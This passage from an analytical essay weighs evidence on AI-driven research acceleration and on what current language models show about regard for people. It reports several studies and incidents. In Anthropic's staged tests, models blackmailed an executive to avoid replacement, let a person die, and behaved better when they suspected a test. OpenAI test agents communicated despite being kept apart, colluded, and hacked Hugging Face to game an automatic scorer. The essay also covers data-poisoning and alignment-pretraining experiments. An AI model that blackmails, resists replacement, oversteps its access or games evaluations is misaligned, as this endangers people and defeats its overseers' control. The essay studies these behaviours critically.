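This is better evidence than the companies' own statements, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback but says the details could help other companies go faster. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be speeding up. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according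 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. The question is reasonable, because METR heard that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The system that is improving is a company whose staff use AI, and they can still decide to do something else.

Part of the acceleration may have other causes. METR warned that progress might have been unusually slow in its starting period, and Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Such a method can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

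The most dramatic figure, and the least reliable, comes from informal polls in which Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. An earlier review by METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

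### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI assistants made every researcher twice as fast and then stopped getting better at research, progress would settle at the higher speed, which would not amount to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. It would if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raised the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. Better algorithms affect that rate in two ways, which add together. They make new algorithms easier or harder to find, and they make the AI systems that look for new ones more capable.

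Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, and they estimate that each point has recently added about 9 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent would multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15 per cent would multiply it by four. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the effect is growing. The 9 per cent estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so if engineers overestimate this, the true figure is further below 15 per cent.

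The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much wider. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. Both estimates date from September 2026, before METR's assessment. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

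OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating is the company's judgement of its own product, and Astra is the first model it has released with that rating. The tests include diagnosing why real experiments failed and speeding up the training of a small language model. The results show that the model can do useful research tasks, but not that each generation will speed up the next by enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

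In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI had improved in fields where a computer can check the answers, and he expects the same in AI research. Much of that research consists of tasks with clear scores, but choosing which problem to work on does not, and METR's figures cover only well-defined tasks. On the available evidence, a self-sustaining explosion has not begun, but nobody can confidently rule out one beginning within a few years.

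### What would settle the question

The clearest test would be for a company to stop hiring and stop adding computers, then see whether its models still improved at an increasing rate. Companies racing each other are unlikely to do this, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that would be easier to publish: how fast companies' algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures to the government and to independent auditors.

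A company could also randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and a year-old model to others, then compare what the teams achieved after several months. This would replace employees' guesses with a measurement. It would not show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the whole company from speeding up, so researchers would also have to find out how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

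If machines did nearly all the research for several years and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. Evidence in favour might arrive too late to be of much use. In the mathematical model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid without this amplification.

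### What the five views need

Without an intelligence explosion, each of the five views about machines and people could still be at least partly right. The indifference view would no longer include a single unstoppable machine, but the gradual handover would still be possible. The view that machines would keep humans would be stronger, because people would remain useful for longer and would have time to set up something like Salib and Goldstein's legal rights for machines.

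Shiller's plan for humanity to die out gently doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and neither does the danger from people who command machines. If an explosion is unlikely, critics who blame stories for the fear of machines would be right about that scenario, but they would still have to answer the arguments that don't require one.

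## What present AI systems show about machines' regard for people

With or without an intelligence explosion, people's prospects depend on what capable machines would want. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so researchers study language models, AI systems that learn from a very large body of human writing to predict and produce text. These models are a poor substitute, because a kind answer may show only that people often write kind things, and because the models still depend on people, as the paperclip machine did while it treated its staff well.

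In 2025 Anthropic staged a scenario in which a model handling a company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail at rates of up to 96% when something threatened their goals or existence (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic admitted was very contrived, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test.

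Anthropic also compared runs by what its own model, Claude Opus 4, had written about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it described events as real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it described them as a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a model can look much safer than it is if it detects that it is being tested.

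### A taste for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that other language models describe. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, 250 films from Wikipedia and 100 scientific papers from the papers' own abstracts. Five models each wrote another description of every item. The same models then recommended one description from each pair of human and machine versions, without being told who had written which. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's version.

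| | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the difference between how often models and people chose them. That difference is 53 percentage points for products described by GPT-4, and it disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because only about six people judged each kind of item.

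Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. This habit is more likely to hide a bias towards machine-written text than to create one. A model that picks the first text in 80 per cent of cases, regardless of who wrote it, and the machine's text in 90 per cent of the rest, chooses the machine's text in only 58 per cent of cases overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

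The models seem to share a taste in prose. If they were instead taking sides against humans, one might expect each to like its own writing best. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices and found no clear sign of this. Models chose their own text about two points more often than expected, which could easily be chance, and the data would probably have revealed a preference of 3.4 points or more. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the models may be reacting to a familiar style, which then makes the product itself seem better.

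Sellers who write their labels by hand lose sales if shoppers trust printed labels more, even if the shoppers have nothing against them. If AI assistants did most of the world's shopping and hiring, anyone who could not afford a good language model would be at a disadvantage, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". In their more speculative scenario, AI agents trade mostly with one another and gradually push people out of the economy. This would resemble the gradual loss of power that Kulveit described elsewhere.

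### What a life is worth to a model

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to measuring regard for people. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would explain the choices. If a model is as likely to choose one life in one country as ten in another, its exchange rate is ten to one. The choices made by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. They also implied that the model's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such models have coherent values and do not just repeat the biases in their training text.

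Critics object that these preferences are unstable, because a model's answer can change with the wording, the order of the options or permission to call two lives equal. Żatuchin's figures show the effect of order, although they concern choices among products, papers and films. In 27 sets of choices for which he knew the order, the order alone typically decided about 40 per cent of the items, and in one set it decided 84 per cent. Asking each question in both orders removes much of this effect, but it does not help if the model had no preference until someone forced it to choose.

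Even taken at face value, an exchange rate of ten to one shows prejudice rather than indifference, because the lives on both sides count for something. A machine that cared only about paperclips would value a single paperclip above any number of lives. The finding that GPT-4o ranked itself above some people is more worrying, but it comes from answers to a questionnaire, and people say things in questionnaires that they would never act on.

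### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained private records from Hugging Face before it shut them out.

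The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face's computers to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Because of flaws in the test, many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but it did not, so METR thinks they could have passed without attacking anyone.

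The attack looks much more like indifference than malice, since the agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face or its staff. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would be useful. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part. Knowing that the attack was wrong did not stop them, which is what Häggström expected of a machine that understands morality without sharing it.

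There were exceptions, including an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation. One reader wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it.

The agents did show something like care, but for one another. METR found a general inclination to help "peers", and some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. HAL and Omohundro's chess robot would not have done this. But the sacrifice was often small, because the organising agents looked for volunteers who had little time left or thought they had already failed. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some circumstances, so this behaviour may have been partly obedience.

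The transcripts were so long that METR relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. About 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading answers. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. No lives were at stake, so the incident does not show whether the agents would have harmed a person to get a passing score.

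In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. These opinions are compatible, because people who fear indifferent machines have argued all along that trying very hard could be enough to cause a disaster.

### Stories in the training text

Fiction may affect machines more directly than it affects human readers. Companies train language models on huge collections of text, which include novels, film summaries and essays predicting that AI will turn on its makers. Training teaches a model to continue a text to fit what came before. When a company then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, much of the model's information about that role comes from what people have written about AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could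 be a problem* describes the worry that such texts teach models to play the part of a hostile machine.

Alexander Turner, who had published the theorems about keeping options open, suggested that a model which learns to predict essays about AI having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. He made the argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), where misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. If he is right, people who publish warnings about AI are adding slightly to the danger. One commenter replied that a few writers censoring themselves would make no difference among trillions of words of training text. Turner wanted researchers to test whether the effect was strong by mixing gloomy text into a model's training from the start. He told the publication Transformer that the idea was still "pretty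 hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, such as HAL, removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

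They then gave each model thousands of situations and had it choose between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

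| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the model choose better, so that discussion evidently did some harm. But adding bad examples had a small effect in the first group of situations and none in the second, while adding good examples had a very large effect in both. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice, so web text had not given it a strong preference for the bad action. The good examples taught it much more clearly what an AI should do. Many of them described an AI that considers the bad option before rejecting it, which a model that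 has read almost nothing about AI would never have seen.

Companies train their models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did the same, using conversations and examples of safe behaviour. They then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose badly in 34 per cent of cases, and the one with good examples did so in 9 per cent. The model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, contrary to what Turner's hypothesis would suggest. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

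These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and training was so expensive that there was only one of each main kind. They chose between two answers to each question and had no chance to act. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots.

In May 2026, Anthropic said the main cause of Claude's blackmail in the company's own tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that the model had probably learned the behaviour from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports that Anthropic also said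 later versions of Claude no longer blackmailed anyone after changes to their training.

The improvement does not prove that stories caused the behaviour, since a remedy can work without removing the cause of a problem. Blaming fiction is also more comfortable for a company than blaming its own training methods. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible for this test. An adulterous executive, a secret and a threatened machine resemble the start of a thriller, and a model that has learned from thousands of thrillers may have continued the plot. The explanation fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. Few novels are about machines that break in somewhere to find out how a test is scored, whereas training that rewards a model for passing tests could easily produce that behaviour.

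### Models compared with fictional machines

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked in *SciFi-Benchmark* how a modern model would behave in the place of HAL or Skynet. They had a language model recall moments in 824 books, films and television series, including some non-fiction, when a machine made an important decision, and invent alternatives to what the machine did. People judged 264 of the possible actions, in 51 situations, and the researchers compared these judgments with the choices of the fictional machines and of Google's model Gemini.

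The fictional machines did what people approved of in 21 per cent of cases. Gemini's answers matched people's judgements in 79 per cent of cases, and in 96 per cent when its instructions included a list of ethical rules derived from other stories. When Gemini was given such rules and asked to act as Bostrom's paperclip machine, it chose to look for methods that harmed nobody.

The contrast is less impressive than it sounds. The fictional machines score low because stories need conflict. The researchers also counted only what each of those machines did, whereas they asked Gemini to judge which of several actions were acceptable. Like GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer, Gemini's score shows only that it can give the answers people want. The language model also got some of the plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks humanity to preserve life on the planet, not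 to save itself.

In the same study, prompts designed to push Gemini towards bad choices reduced its agreement with people to 23 per cent, hardly better than that of the fictional machines. Adding the ethical rules raised it to 92 per cent. A model's apparent values can therefore depend heavily on who writes its instructions, and that person can leave out the rules. The rules also need careful wording. One, derived from *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception that both HAL and Skynet could have claimed.

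### Results that would favour each view

Researchers could give agents a long task in which harming a simulated bystander saves time. They could vary whether the agents need the bystander's help and whether anyone is likely to find out. If the agents spared people only when it was useful or when someone was watching, that would favour the indifference view. If they gave up part of their score to protect people who could do nothing for them, that would favour the view that machines will value humans. Even a very small sacrifice would be enough for Christiano's argument. The test would be informative only if the agents believed the situation was real.

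Anyone who fears the people in command of AI more than the AI itself would test whether models obey harmful orders. An owner could order a model to cut off a town's electricity or falsify an election. If models refused such orders from everyone, including the companies that made them, a small group would find it harder to use machines against everybody else. Gemini's response to hostile prompts is evidence against such refusal, although the choices were hypothetical. Refusal would do little for people who lost their jobs to automation, since an order to automate an office is legal.

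To test how much stories matter, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without hostile machines, then give both the same difficult tasks and reward only success. Tice and colleagues did not include this second step. If only the first model learned to cheat and resist being switched off, critics who blame stories would have a strong case, though the stories would have made machines behave badly as well as misleading people. If both models did, removing the stories would not solve the problem.

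Experiments on how machines treat people cannot show whether replacing people with machines would be a loss. That depends partly on whether the machines are conscious. A language model's statements about its own consciousness are little better as evidence than those of Moravec's programmed robot, because the model has learned from many human descriptions of joy and pain.
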